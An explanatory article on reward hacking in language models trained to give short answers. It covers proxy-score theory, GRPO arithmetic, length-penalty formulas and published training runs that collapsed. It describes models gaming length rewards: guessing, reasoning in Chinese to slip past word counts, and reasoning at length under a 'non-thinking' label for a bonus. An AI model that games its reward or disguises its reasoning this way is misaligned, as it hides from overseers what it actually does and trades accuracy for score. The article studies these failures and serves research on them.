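# Reward hacking and repetition loops in AI systems optimised for brevity and other proxy scores

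## Proxy scores, response length and how a language model writes

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high reward by exploiting a gap between the reward and what its designers intended. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are prone to it when their training rewards something easy to count, such as the length of an answer. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a developer who wants concise answers can reward answers with fewer tokens. The model may then shorten its answers by cutting padding or by cutting the reasoning that made them right, and either cut can earn the same reward, because the reward depends only on the number of tokens.

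Repetition loops are a separate failure in which a model repeats a phrase, a line of reasoning or a correction, sometimes until it reaches its output limit. Loops also occur in models not trained to be brief, and training for brevity can go wrong without causing loops, so any claim that the two are linked needs its own evidence.

In length collapse, a model's outputs become very short and leave out reasoning the task needs. In a verbatim loop, the model repeats a span of text word for word, often until it reaches the output limit. In a self-correction loop, the model keeps revising its answer without settling on one, whether or not the wording repeats.

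### Proxy scores and Goodhart's law

A proxy score is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the goal it stands for. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem with doing this in a 1975 article on monetary policy, and later writers turned his point into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. For example, a short average hospital stay often goes with good care, because patients who recover quickly leave quickly. Once managers press for shorter stays, staff can improve the figure by discharging people too early, and some of those patients come back as emergencies.

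*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as r* − r̃, where r* is the true value of an answer, which nobody can observe directly, and r̃ is the proxy reward used in training. Early in training the two tend to rise together, since answers that score well usually are better. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the score's designers never considered, where a higher score no longer reliably means a better answer. The paper attributes this to compression: a score reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, so very different answers can receive the same reward. A token count is an extreme case, because it gives a correct answer and a wrong answer the same score if both are forty tokens long.

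Definitions of reward hacking differ in how much harm they require. Wang and colleagues reserve the term for optimisation that raises the proxy while lowering the true value. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the model obtain a high reward without fulfilling the actual objective. A padded answer that is no less accurate than a short one may count as hacking under the looser definition but not the stricter one. The looser definition is more useful for questions of length, because padding wastes time and money even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Under either definition, a model that drops only empty pleasantries has not hacked its reward, because its score has risen for the intended reason.

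### One token at a time

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. As Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, explains, each choice changes every distribution that follows, and nothing in the basic procedure checks whether a whole paragraph repeats an earlier one. The process stops when the rule picks a special end token or the output reaches a preset maximum. The length of an answer therefore depends on many small choices, including whether to stop at each step.

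In this example, which uses invented numbers, the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and only five tokens can come next. The second column gives the model's own probabilities, and the others give each token's chance under different decoding rules.

| Next token | Model's probability | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 50% | 100% | 73% | 35% | 67% |
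| bed | 25% | 0% | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| floor | 15% | 0% | 7% | 19% | 0% |
| roof | 8% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 0% |
| piano | 2% | 0% | under 1% | 7% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it always ends the example sentence with "sofa". The other rules draw a token at random. With temperature, written T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T before the draw and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, which favours the most probable tokens, and at 2 it takes their square roots, which gives less probable tokens more of a chance. Top-p sampling adds tokens in order of probability until their combined probability reaches p, discards the rest and draws from those it kept. If p is 0.7, "sofa" alone is not enough, but adding "bed" brings the total to 75%, so the program discards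 the other three tokens.

A very low temperature can restrict a model to a single continuation, while a very high one lets it pick tokens that make no sense. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 for a late stage of training its reasoning model R1, because higher values led to incoherent text.

### How a reward changes the model

A model's probabilities come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the weights so that outputs with a higher reward become more likely. Much of the recent work on length uses one RL method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In outline, it has four steps.

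1. The current model answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. DeepSeek drew 64 answers per question in its 2024 work and 16 for R1.
2. A reward function gives each answer a number. In mathematics this can be a simple rule that compares the final result with the known solution.
3. The program works out each answer's advantage, meaning how far the answer stands above or below its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
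4. An update to the weights makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. A cap on the size of each change, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, keep the update moderate.

If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the reward gives the model little or nothing to learn from.

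Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a useless sentence in a correct answer as much as the step that solved the problem. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this gives extra weight to questions whose answers receive similar scores. If two correct answers earn 1.00 and 0.98 because one loses 0.02 for being long, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one had been right and the other wrong. When a model already answers reliably, a slight preference for brevity can therefore become the entire training signal.

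GRPO can also make responses longer without any reward for length. *OR Else* (2026) cites Dr. GRPO, an earlier corrected version of the method, whose designers identified a bias that can favour longer responses. The bias may arise because the original formula averages over the tokens of each answer, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short wrong one.

### Why length became a target

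The first length problem in modern chatbots was that they wrote too much. Developers commonly trained them by RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer, and RL then raises the predicted preference. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined what this process improved. They trained models of seven billion parameters, small by current standards, on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human judgements, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers from before and after training within the same 20-token range of lengths, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share was 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions, where answers had little room to grow because they started close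 to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the model it started from in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the conversations, it won 64%, against 63% for ordinary RLHF. Language models judged the comparisons, and the researchers warned that these judges may favour longer answers. However, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the WebGPT comparisons, although those answers were longer than the length-trained model's. Training for length had evidently changed something else too, perhaps how much the answers described.

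Chen, Zhu and colleagues called verbosity the most common form of reward hacking in practice, and blamed it largely on human raters who prefer longer responses. To counter it, they built a reward model with two outputs, one tied to length and the other trained to be independent of it, and discarded the length output before RL began. By 2025 the bias was well known, and DeepSeek guarded against it when building a reward model for helpfulness by making sure that the preferred and rejected answers in its data had comparable lengths.

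Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before the final answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with rewards for correct answers and for a required format. Its responses grew steadily longer even though length was not rewarded, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's limit started at 32,768 tokens per answer and later doubled, compared with 1,024 in DeepSeek's 2024 experiments.

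Rewarding a model for longer responses can fail to improve its reasoning, even though good reasoning is sometimes long. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a small image-and-text model for length. Its responses grew substantially longer, but its accuracy stayed about the same. One small model is limited evidence, though the result is consistent with older findings from chatbots.

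Long reasoning also costs money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads. Much of the output may never reach the user. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, reasoning tokens are not visible through the API but still take up space in the model's context and are billed. In an example from a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, the model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens for a visible answer of 300, and the customer pays the output rate on all 3,300.

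Within a few months, companies adopted targets for using more AI tokens and then for using fewer, though token counts don't measure finished work. In April, Tangermann's *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (2026) reported that technology executives were rating employees by how many tokens they used, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". By June, *Goodbye to tokenmaxxing and hello to token efficiency* (2026), an opinion piece in the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, was announcing the opposite trend.

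Readers have their own reasons to want less text, and there are better ways to measure excess length than a raw token count. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a test made of prompts that need only a short reply. For each prompt, its designers define a baseline, the shortest response that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient, and the score is how much longer a model's answer is. Unlike a token count, this baseline accounts for correctness.

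### Three places to impose brevity

A developer can put pressure on response length through the training reward, the prompt or a product setting, and that choice determines what does the optimising.

When the training reward includes a length penalty, which lowers the score of longer outputs, leaving out a necessary check can raise the total reward. RL changes the weights in whatever way raises that total, so the model can learn to leave out the check. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, and the habit stays in the weights after training ends.

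An instruction such as "answer in two sentences" doesn't change a model's weights, and neither does a reasoning-effort setting, which tells the model how much work to put into a request. OpenAI offers such a setting for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Effort* documentation describes five levels for its current models, from low to max. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It is a poor control for the length of the visible reply. On Claude Fable 5.2 it barely changes the length, and Anthropic advises developers to ask for shorter replies in the prompt. Effort does change the work behind the reply. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide to its coding tool, lists how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it carries a task before checking in with the user. At low effort in long agent tasks, Claude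 Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, stop early or omit a check, according to the *Effort* page.

The outcome can look just like a model that has hacked a length penalty, but the model has no reward to hack at that point. It is the developer who is relying on a proxy, the token bill. The developer turns the effort down, sees the bill fall and keeps the change, perhaps without measuring how many tasks now fail. Anthropic argues in its training material for customers that cost per completed task matters more than cost per token, and that an expensive model that solves a problem in one pass can be cheaper than a weaker one that needs several attempts. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells the expensive models, but the arithmetic holds regardless, since redoing a failed answer adds to the cost of the task.

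Earlier training can blur this division. A model learns how to respond to "be brief", and if its training rewarded short answers whenever a prompt asked for them, a curt and wrong reply may be a hack it learned then, triggered by the instruction. A researcher cannot tell from a single reply whether this happened. They would need to know what the training rewarded, or compare the same model before and after that training.

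## How a length penalty works and how it is gamed

The simplest length penalty takes a fixed charge off the reward for every token, whether or not the answer is right:

R = correct − g × length

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, length is the number of tokens in the output, and g is the penalty per token. A value of g that seems negligible, such as 0.0001, can add up to a large penalty because small reasoning models often write 8,000 tokens or more on a competition problem. The penalty is 0.8 for 8,000 tokens and 0.001 for a 10-token guess. The long attempt therefore scores higher on average only if its chance of being correct is more than 79.9 percentage points above that of the guess.

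Suppose a model solves 70% of such problems when it works through them and 5% when it guesses. Working through them earns an average reward of 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 and guessing earns 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.049, so training teaches the model to guess. Its average reward rises while its accuracy falls, which is reward hacking even under the strict definition. Extra tokens raise the average reward only when the accuracy they add exceeds g times their number, and hard problems fail this test first because they need the most tokens. Lowering g to 0.00001 reduces the penalty on the 8,000-token solution to 0.08, but it also reduces the penalty on 300 tokens of padding in an easy answer to 0.003. Training then does little to discourage the padding unless the method magnifies small differences in reward, as GRPO does.

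### Charging only correct answers

A developer can remove the incentive to give short wrong answers by scoring every wrong answer zero, whatever its length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which a correct answer earns 1 − g × length. With g back at 0.0001, working through the hard problems now earns 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 on average, while guessing earns about 0.05. A 500-token shortcut that is right only 20% of the time still earns more than either, at 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19.

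Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, also charge only correct answers, but they measure length against the model's other answers to the same question:

R = correct × (1 − a × sigmoid(z))

z = (length − mean length) ÷ standard deviation of length

The program calculates the mean and standard deviation of length over the correct answers in the group. The sigmoid is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 for an answer of average length, close to 1 for a far longer one and close to 0 for a far shorter one. The developer sets the strength of the penalty with a, which lies between 0 and 1. Answers are compared only with others to the same question, so those to a hard problem aren't penalised more just for needing more tokens. A correct answer always scores more than 1 − a, so every correct answer scores higher than every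 wrong one.

This protects individual answers, but a habit of answering can still raise the average reward while producing more mistakes. A habit's average reward is its accuracy multiplied by the average reward for its correct answers. Suppose a = 0.4 and a model has two habits, one that works problems out in full and typically has a sigmoid of 0.7, and a shorter one with a sigmoid of 0.3. These values correspond to lengths about 0.85 standard deviations above and below the mean. A correct answer receives 0.72 with full working and 0.88 with the shorter habit. If full working is right 90% of the time, its average reward is 0.648, which the shorter habit matches at an accuracy of 0.648 ÷ 0.88, or about 74%. Training therefore favours the shorter habit even if it produces up to 16 more wrong answers per hundred questions. The break-even accuracy is about 86% with a = 0.1 and 88% with a = 0.05.

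The gain from switching doesn't last. Once short answers have become the norm, the group's mean length has fallen too, so the typical sigmoid is 0.5 again and a typical correct answer earns 0.8. At 74% accuracy, the model's average reward is about 0.59, down from 0.72 before the switch, when all its answers were long and 90% were right. Each update compares answers only within a group, so repeatedly favouring the better-rewarded answers can lower both accuracy and average reward.

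Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty preserves accuracy under idealised conditions. They assume that every question has a correct answer and that the model can learn any set of probabilities for each question independently. Moving probability from a wrong answer to a correct one then always raises the reward, so the model with the highest reward makes no mistakes. A real model uses the same weights for every question, and it may be unable to solve some problems briefly. The proof covers only the result of perfect optimisation, so it doesn't establish what a short training run does to a small model.

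Other penalties measure length against something else. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for going over or under it. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores each answer's length on a scale from the shortest to the longest answer in its group. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, use the length of the shortest correct answer as the target. ThinkPrune caps the output during training instead of adding a length term to the reward, so an answer still unfinished at the cap can't earn the reward for being correct. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests L1, ThinkPrune and the Kimi penalty for a separate risk, that a shorter reasoning trace gives a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

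The table simplifies the formulas, several of which Yi and colleagues compare on a conference poster. In the table, d is the distance between an answer's length and the target, and a and b are weights the developer chooses.

| Penalty | A correct answer earns | A wrong answer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Flat charge | 1 − g × length | −g × length |
| Charge on correct answers only | 1 − g × length | 0 |
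| Arora and Zanette | 1 − a × sigmoid(z) | 0 |
| L1 | 1 − a × d | −a × d |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.5 if shortest in the group, 0.5 if longest | 0 in the shorter half of the range, down to −0.5 if longest |
| ShorterBetter | a − b × d | −b × d |

The right-hand column matters most on questions the model can't yet solve. If every answer in a group is wrong and wrong answers earn zero, the model learns nothing from that group. Under a flat length penalty or the Kimi formula, it learns to give shorter wrong answers.

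### What the penalty saved and what it cost

Arora and Zanette applied their penalty to two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training existing models on R1's output. They used 3,200 mathematics problems, sampled eight answers to each and ran 100 steps of RL in about 20 hours. They tested the models on GSM8K (school-level word problems), the harder MATH500 and the 2024 AIME. Each cell below shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average output in tokens and its accuracy.

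| Penalty strength (a) | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626; 92.6% | 4,044; 93.3% | 13,173; 55.7% |
| 0 (RL, no penalty) | 1,346; 93.6% | 3,340; 92.7% | 11,725; 53.7% |
| 0.05 | 943; 92.7% | 3,259; 92.3% | 10,768; 56.0% |
| 0.1 | 813; 91.7% | 2,824; 92.1% | 10,893; 51.3% |
| 0.2 | 249; 88.9% | 1,978; 88.3% | 9,209; 53.3% |
| 0.4 | 106; 82.3% | 1,719; 83.3% | 9,832; 51.3% |

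At a = 0.1, the model used half as many tokens on GSM8K as before training and 30% fewer on MATH500, and lost about one percentage point of accuracy on each. The penalty was not the only cause of the shorter answers, because RL without it also cut MATH500 answers by 17%. Arora and Zanette suggest this happened because the starting models had never been through RL or because the training problems were too easy. The AIME results are harder to interpret because the test has only 30 questions. Even with ten answers sampled per question, accuracy varied by a few points with no clear relation to a.

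The penalty removed some text that was plainly unnecessary. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "How much is 1+1?" with more than a page of reasoning that included apples, Boolean algebra and Roman numerals. After training at a = 0.4, it added the two numbers in a few lines.

At that setting it also scored about 11 points lower on GSM8K and 9 points lower on MATH500 than after RL without a penalty. The smaller model fell from 85.8% to 68.9% on GSM8K. Arora and Zanette think that answers shortened too fast for the models to adapt. The break-even arithmetic points to another cause that may explain the drop: at a = 0.4, giving shorter answers can earn more reward overall despite accuracy losses of this size. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

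Simpler ways of saving tokens did worse. Without further training, the 7-billion-parameter model cut off at 8,000 tokens scored 88.6% on MATH500 with an average of 3,321 tokens, which is both longer and less accurate than the trained model at a = 0.1. A copy trained to imitate the shortest correct solution among eight attempts at each problem scored only 20.0% on the AIME, down from 55.7%. Selecting the shortest correct solutions may favour shortcuts that happened to work on those problems but fail on others.

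A moderate penalty can improve accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with several penalties at many strengths. Accuracy often rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or declined. In the clearest case, a model trained with a well-chosen penalty solved 24.7% of AIME problems using about 6,600 tokens each, compared with 19.5% using over 12,000 tokens each without a penalty. For another model, training without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised version.

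Nohara and colleagues traced the decline at long lengths to scatter among the model's answers. They drew many answers to each problem and found that the most common answer kept getting more accurate as outputs grew longer, while individual answers strayed from it more often. In most of the settings they show, very short outputs scattered too, because the model had not yet settled on a dominant answer. The best penalty strength differed between models and methods, so developers have to find it by trial for each combination.

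### How GRPO magnifies a small penalty

Arora and Zanette deliberately left out one step of GRPO, the division of each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that every answer in a group is correct and that the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − a and 1. The mean is then 1 − a/2 and the standard deviation is a/√12. The shortest answer's reward is a/2 above the mean, so dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of √3 (about 1.73), whatever the value of a. With this step, a penalty of a = 0.01 would therefore push the model towards brevity as hard as a penalty of a = 0.4. The shortest answer would also get the same advantage as the only correct answer in a group of four under GRPO.

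When Arora and Zanette restored the division, length and accuracy both dropped rapidly. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) abandoned GRPO for the same reason in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*. In their trials, the model very quickly learned to shorten its answers at the expense of accuracy.

Subtracting the group mean can also cause training to discourage correct answers, a risk that *SmartThinker* (2026) describes for fixed-strength penalties. If a = 0.4 and a group has seven correct answers with an average reward of 0.8 and one wrong answer with a reward of 0, the group mean is 0.7. A long correct answer with a sigmoid of 0.9 earns 0.64, which is below the mean, so the update makes it less probable. This happens more easily on questions the model already answers reliably, because fewer wrong answers pull the mean down.

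### Training runs that collapsed

Ling and colleagues wanted to penalise length heavily on easy questions and lightly on hard ones. Their formula gives a correct answer a score of 1 + α ÷ √length and a wrong answer zero. The bonus falls sharply between 100 and 200 tokens but barely changes between 8,000 and 9,000. They trained the same two DeepSeek models as Arora and Zanette, but only on GSM8K problems and with a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer. Answers over the limit counted as wrong, which also encouraged shorter answers.

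Moderate settings worked. With α = 4, the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K answers shrank from 1,629 tokens to 218, at a cost of 2.5 points of accuracy. The collapse came at the top of the range:

| α | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,629; 92.6% | 4,141; 92.4% | 12,816; 54.7% |
| 4 | 218; 90.1% | 1,906; 91.3% | 9,058; 55.7% |
| 8 | 139; 91.9% | 1,362; 88.5% | 9,618; 50.7% |
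| 10 | 133; 87.6% | 816; 78.9% | 7,242; 42.3% |

With α = 10, a correct answer of 1,629 tokens receives a reward of about 1.25 and one of 133 tokens about 1.87, so accuracy on GSM8K could have fallen from 92.6% to about 62% without lowering the average reward. The model lost only five points on that test, but over 13 on MATH500 and 12 on the AIME, neither of which was used to compute the reward. It had evidently learned from easy problems to be brief in general, which hurt its accuracy more on harder ones. The trade-off between length and accuracy does not explain why the drop was so sudden, since at α = 8 shorter answers would have offset almost as large a loss. Ling and colleagues, discussing penalties of the other kind, suggest that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

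They also tried Arora and Zanette's penalty in their own set-up. At a = 0.4, both sizes of model gave much shorter and less accurate answers on MATH500 and the AIME. The failure at that strength is therefore not limited to one laboratory's training data.

Ling and colleagues were surprised that training with the new penalty made the model skip its separate reasoning trace on many questions. The original model wrote a trace for every question. The trained model wrote one for only 26 of 1,319 questions on GSM8K, but for 162 of 500 on MATH500 and all 30 on the AIME. Ling and colleagues think the model learned which questions are easy enough to answer directly, and the pattern across the three tests supports this. The model can also still show working in its answer when it skips the trace. In their example about two friends raising money at a car wash, the original model works out the sum in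 its trace and again in its answer, using 265 tokens. The trained model adds and subtracts once and gets the same result in 54 tokens. The MATH500 result is less reassuring, because the model skipped the trace on about two-thirds of the questions even though they are much harder than those in GSM8K.

Yi and colleagues found that a small change in the target length can make a training run collapse. Their reward sets the target at the length of the shortest correct answer in the group, or at the group's average length when no answer is correct. With this reward, their 7-billion-parameter model's answers to mathematics problems became 62% shorter and its accuracy rose by seven points. In one of two altered versions, they dropped the reward for correctness and always used the length of the shortest answer, right or wrong, as the target. That run unsurprisingly collapsed within 100 steps, because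 nothing in the reward depended on correctness.

The other run, which is more informative, kept the full reward for correctness. Its only change was to set the target to the shortest answer, instead of the average, in groups where every answer was wrong. Training still collapsed within 100 steps. A likely explanation is that rewarding the shortest wrong answer in these groups made the model briefer on other problems too, which left more groups without a correct answer. Using the average as the target does not consistently push the model towards shorter answers in these groups. Yi and colleagues also tried removing the correctness reward while keeping their original target. Accuracy fluctuated widely, but training continued because the target came from correct answers whenever there were any.

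A length reward can also produce output that is far too long. In the blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The only reward was −|20 − length|, with a maximum of zero at exactly 20 characters. The model ended up filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. Every output in a group was then equally long and received the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped learning from the reward. This happened within the first 1% of the training data.

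This run is better described as a failure of optimisation than as reward hacking, Mukherjee's term for it, because the model's outputs were far from the target and earned a very poor reward. The reward could still have been hacked, since it ignored what a summary said and any 20 characters, even nonsense, would have earned the maximum. Mukherjee suggests remedies including a larger model, a lower output limit, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model and a second model to penalise incoherent text.

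### Collapse without a length penalty

Language models could assign the highest probability to very short output long before anyone trained them to reason. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) examined systems that translated English into German. A model's probability for a whole translation is the product of its probabilities for each token, so every added token lowers it. If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 80%, the full translation has a probability of about 1.2%, and an empty output is more probable if the model gives the end token a 2% chance at the start. Stahlberg and Byrne built a search that was guaranteed to find the most probable output, and for 51.8% of 2,169 sentences that output was empty. For a larger model the share was 25.8%. Greedy decoding and the standard search method, which follows a few promising translations at once, had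 hidden the problem because they failed to find the most probable output in these cases and so never produced an empty one.

RL can produce a similar result with no reward for brevity. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. They wanted it to reason before answering. The reward did not depend on length. The model received 3 points for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one. It also gained or lost half a point depending on whether it marked off a reasoning section, and another half-point depending on whether it labelled the answer. Towards step 24,000 of training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the outputs suddenly grew much longer and the reward dropped. The length then fell to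 9 tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to roughly its earlier level.

The required format and the prediction fit in nine tokens. The model earned credit for marking off a reasoning section but not for putting any reasoning in it, and its predictions evidently didn't depend on that reasoning. In the same study, a copy of the model trained to give only the label scored 77.1%, while the best version trained to reason first scored 72.7%. The collapse damaged the explanation, which the researchers wanted but didn't reward.

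A fall to very short outputs does not prove that someone rewarded brevity. To establish the cause, an investigator needs the reward function and, ideally, a second training run that differs only in the length term. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) makes such a comparison for a model that answers questions about sound. Under ordinary GRPO with a reward for the final answer and no length penalty, the average response shrank almost to nothing. The paper's own reward, which also credits substantive reasoning steps and includes a length penalty, kept responses at a steady length. Removing only the penalty made responses grow without limit.

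Mule and colleagues tried to stop the collapse by penalising responses of fewer than 600 characters and adjusting the penalty for drifting from the original model. The new version repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction, an early sign of the problems that rewarding longer output can cause. Training on written examples of reasoning before RL worked better, and two versions trained this way kept their reasoning coherent. A third, trained with Dr. GRPO, wrote less reasoning as training went on. It often justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

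## What models omit or move elsewhere to look brief

A model can improve its length score by putting its reasoning where the scoring program doesn't count it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* recounts a 2025 result from MacDermott and colleagues, in which models penalised for the number of words they used learned to reason in Chinese. This is probably because Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that separates words at spaces can count a whole sentence as one word.

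A model can also shorten its output by leaving out part of the task. This saves money, but the user may not notice what is missing. Moving the reasoning elsewhere saves little or no money, though it may keep the answers accurate.

### Reasoning under a "non-thinking" label

A hybrid reasoning model can either write a reasoning trace before its answer or answer directly. Several research groups have used RL to teach models to choose between these modes based on how hard the question is. To encourage direct answers, they reward a correct answer more if the model skipped the trace. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can earn the higher reward and still reason at length.

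1. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the reasoning trace.
2. The model's first token is the marker that closes the trace. The trace is empty, so the scoring program labels the response "non-thinking".
3. The model then reasons at length in the space meant for the final answer, with the doubts and fresh starts of an ordinary trace.
4. If the result is correct, the program gives the higher reward for a non-thinking answer.

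Their example comes from a model trained with AutoThink, a 2025 method. The problem is about a nine-kilometre walk with a stop at a coffee shop. The response opens with the closing marker, continues with "Wait" and "Alternatively", and produces the marker again before giving the correct answer, 204 minutes.

The basic AutoThink reward encourages models to reason under the non-thinking label. A thinking response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, while a non-thinking response earns 2 or −1. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems by reasoning and 40% by answering directly. Open reasoning earns 0.8 on average and direct answers earn 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the reward correctly favours reasoning. But reasoning under the non-thinking label earns 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4, more than either. For a given accuracy p, the label changes the average reward from p to 3p − 1, which is higher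 whenever the model is right more than half the time.

Gan and colleagues measured the effect in a published 1.5-billion-parameter AutoThink model from the first of the method's three training stages. On the 2024 AIME, its non-thinking responses averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking responses 11,976. The gap was wider on AMC23, a set of easier competition problems, where the averages were 3,980 and 10,114. The two later stages reduced the AIME average for non-thinking responses to 4,537 tokens, which is still long for responses that are supposed to skip deliberation.

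Earlier attempts to prevent this had drawbacks. Thinkless first trains the model on about two million examples so that each mode keeps to its own style. It suppresses the behaviour better than any other method in the comparison, but it needs about 50 times as many examples as there are problems in the RL stage, and a much larger model has to write them. AdaptThink instead sets one token limit for all non-thinking responses. A limit high enough for competition problems leaves room for a hidden trace on an easy question, and lowering it to prevent that would rule out legitimate solutions to hard problems.

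Gan and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on non-thinking responses for each question. After its trace, a thinking response contains a write-up that normally presents the solution without further deliberation. The limit is twice the average length of these write-ups in the group, so an average of 500 tokens gives a limit of 1,000. The limit is also 1,000 if the group contains no thinking responses. A non-thinking response within the limit earns 2 or −1 as before, and one over the limit earns −2 even if its answer is correct. Padding the write-up doesn't increase a thinking response's reward, so the model has little incentive to inflate the limit.

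To check that the limit caused the improvement, they trained the model with and without it and searched the non-thinking responses for words typical of deliberation, such as "Wait". The table shows how often these words appeared, averaged over three mathematics tests.

| Training step | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

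The behaviour was rare at first and almost universal by step 500, so a developer who checked only the early part of a run could miss it. A model could deliberate without using any of these words, but the response lengths support the same conclusion, since non-thinking responses on the 2024 AIME averaged only 995 tokens in the model trained with the limit.

Across five mathematics tests, the trained model's average output fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893, and its accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%. The model skipped the trace in only 1.7% of its responses on the 2024 AIME, so skipping explains little of the reduction on hard problems. Most of that reduction came from shorter thinking responses. The limit of about 16,000 tokens during training may have contributed, in the same way as ThinkPrune's cap.

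### Thinking leakage

The distinction between the modes can also break down when the label earns no bonus. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied hybrid models that had received further training only in non-thinking mode, so they had no choice of mode to exploit. Such training often improves accuracy, and Liu and Honavar asked whether the models had become better at answering directly or had begun to use their thinking behaviour in non-thinking mode, which the paper calls thinking leakage.

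Liu and Honavar examined three models with four to eight billion parameters, trained by GRPO, by imitation of worked examples or by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces lists of numbers called activations. Liu and Honavar averaged the activations at layer 20 over text written in thinking mode, then subtracted the same average for non-thinking mode. The difference is a direction in activation space from the model's usual non-thinking state to its usual thinking state.

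Training moved the non-thinking state in that direction. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 500 steps of GRPO more than halved the distance between the two states, mainly by moving the non-thinking state. Versions with higher accuracy in non-thinking mode had generally moved further, and their answers contained more words typical of deliberation. Liu and Honavar also tried a direction based on the tidy write-ups that follow a trace. The models barely moved along it, which suggests that training had not simply taught them to present solutions better.

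To test whether the drift improved accuracy or was only correlated with it, they altered the activations directly. They first added the thinking direction to the models from before the extra training, while each one answered in non-thinking mode. This alone reproduced between 92% and 110% of the best trained version's gain in accuracy. They then subtracted from trained versions the drift that each had acquired. In the nine versions that had both improved and moved towards thinking, this removed between 42% and 79% of the gain. For example, if training had raised a model's accuracy from 20% to 40%, removing 50% of the gain would lower it to 30%.

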